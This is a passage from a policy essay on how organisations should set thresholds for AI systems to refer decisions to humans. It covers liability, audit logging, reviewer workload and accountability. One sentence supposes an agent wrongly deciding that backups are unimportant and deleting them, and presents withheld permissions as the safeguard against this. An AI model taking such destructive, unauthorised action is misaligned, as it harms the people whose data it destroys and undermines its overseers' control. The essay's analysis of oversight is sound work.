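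Some systems cap the share of cases they refer to a human, an approach called bounded abstention. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a more flexible version, in which the penalty for consulting an expert rises as the expert's queue grows. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar practice at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, where staff can adjust the escalation thresholds of AI customer-service agents when the company is short of people. This is sensible for restaurant bookings, but for a more dangerous task the organisation may need to slow the work down instead. Otherwise, a manager who cuts staff also raises the accepted risk without anyone deciding to.

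Wang and colleagues also show that when several agents share one person, no method of ranking each agent separately is always best, because which question the person should answer first depends on what else is waiting. They tested a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In simulations, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. An agent with other work to do can sometimes ask earlier, since it need not sit idle while it waits. But their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it leaves out how too many questions affect the quality of the answers.

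Too little review today could also mean fewer good reviewers later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that automating junior work removes the practice through which people become expert enough to check it. A hospital that lets software read all the easy scans may save money for years before noticing that its new radiologists miss more abnormalities.

### Decisions that need someone to answer for them

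Some people would reject the formula for certain decisions, however small the risk of error. On this view, anyone a court imprisons deserves to have a human weigh the case and answer for the result. Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons would likewise apply even to a weapon that almost never made a mistake.

One reply is that human review often provides much less than this. An official who signs 400 refusals in an afternoon has not weighed any of them. The person who set the threshold may be better able to explain the outcome, at least as a matter of policy. And if human reviewers make more mistakes than the system, requiring human review means that more people suffer wrong decisions.

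The ethical claim is most convincing when an organisation uses power over someone who cannot go elsewhere. It is weaker for an X-ray, where the patient mainly wants the right diagnosis and the hospital can explain the process afterwards. Often only one of the possible outcomes needs a person to decide it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that patients have sued US health insurers, alleging that AI systems improperly denied care their doctors had recommended. An insurer could let software approve treatment alone but require a doctor to decide every refusal. That doctor would need the authority to overrule the software and enough time to read the file.

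### Rules for setting a threshold

An organisation should name one person to own the threshold. That person needs to be responsible for the costs of both review and harm, because the distortions in the table can also arise inside a company. If a radiology manager pays for reviewers out of her own budget while head office pays for claims, her k is 1 and her a is zero, and she will be tempted to escalate nothing. The owner should take the blame for a threshold she cannot justify, but not for every missed danger.

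She should also record why she chose that threshold. A short record can give her estimates of p, L, c and h, the source of each, and the result that would make her tighten the threshold again. Utah's staged pilots don't specify such a result. A court could then compare her reasoning with the Hand formula instead of guessing years later what her reasoning was.

Companies have a reason not to keep such records. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages AI developers from investigating risks, because their findings can be used to show that they knew of a danger, which can expose them to punitive damages. A company that never measures its miss rate should therefore be worse off in court than one that measures it honestly. The EU's presumption against makers that fail to disclose evidence partly achieves this. Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone cannot solve the problem and that regulators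 or independent experts need the power to check.

The system should log every action it takes without review, along with its risk estimate, the threshold at the time and the software version. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for AI agents. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a hospital, since a missed cancer may take two years to discover.

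If the true risk is 1 in 4,000, a random sample of 300 cleared cases has only about a 7% chance of including even one miss. Auditors should therefore also check cases near the threshold and any new type of case, and find out later what happened to the people affected. They should also measure the reviewers' miss rate, since the threshold depends on it.

Some kinds of decisions should always go to a person, including serious actions that nobody can undo and decisions that someone must answer for. The organisation should enforce this through the system's permissions where it can. An agent without the password to delete the backups cannot delete them, even if it wrongly concludes that they are unimportant.

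Finally, an approval should not move blame to a reviewer who lacked the time or information to decide. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly proposes that when a person and an AI system work closely together, the person's share of fault should depend on whether the conditions allowed meaningful judgement. The pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021, did not monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, they were too disengaged to recover when the autopilot handed over control. A request that arrives that late has a miss rate close to 100%, so the formula gives it almost no value.

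A company should not owe an injured person less because a human reviewer was careless. Suppose a programmer has ten minutes and a clear warning that a command will erase a customer's only records, and he approves it anyway. His employer can discipline him, but the customer should still be able to recover the whole loss from the company. The company then owes the same amount whether its AI asks a human or acts alone, so it gains nothing by having the AI ask people questions they cannot answer.
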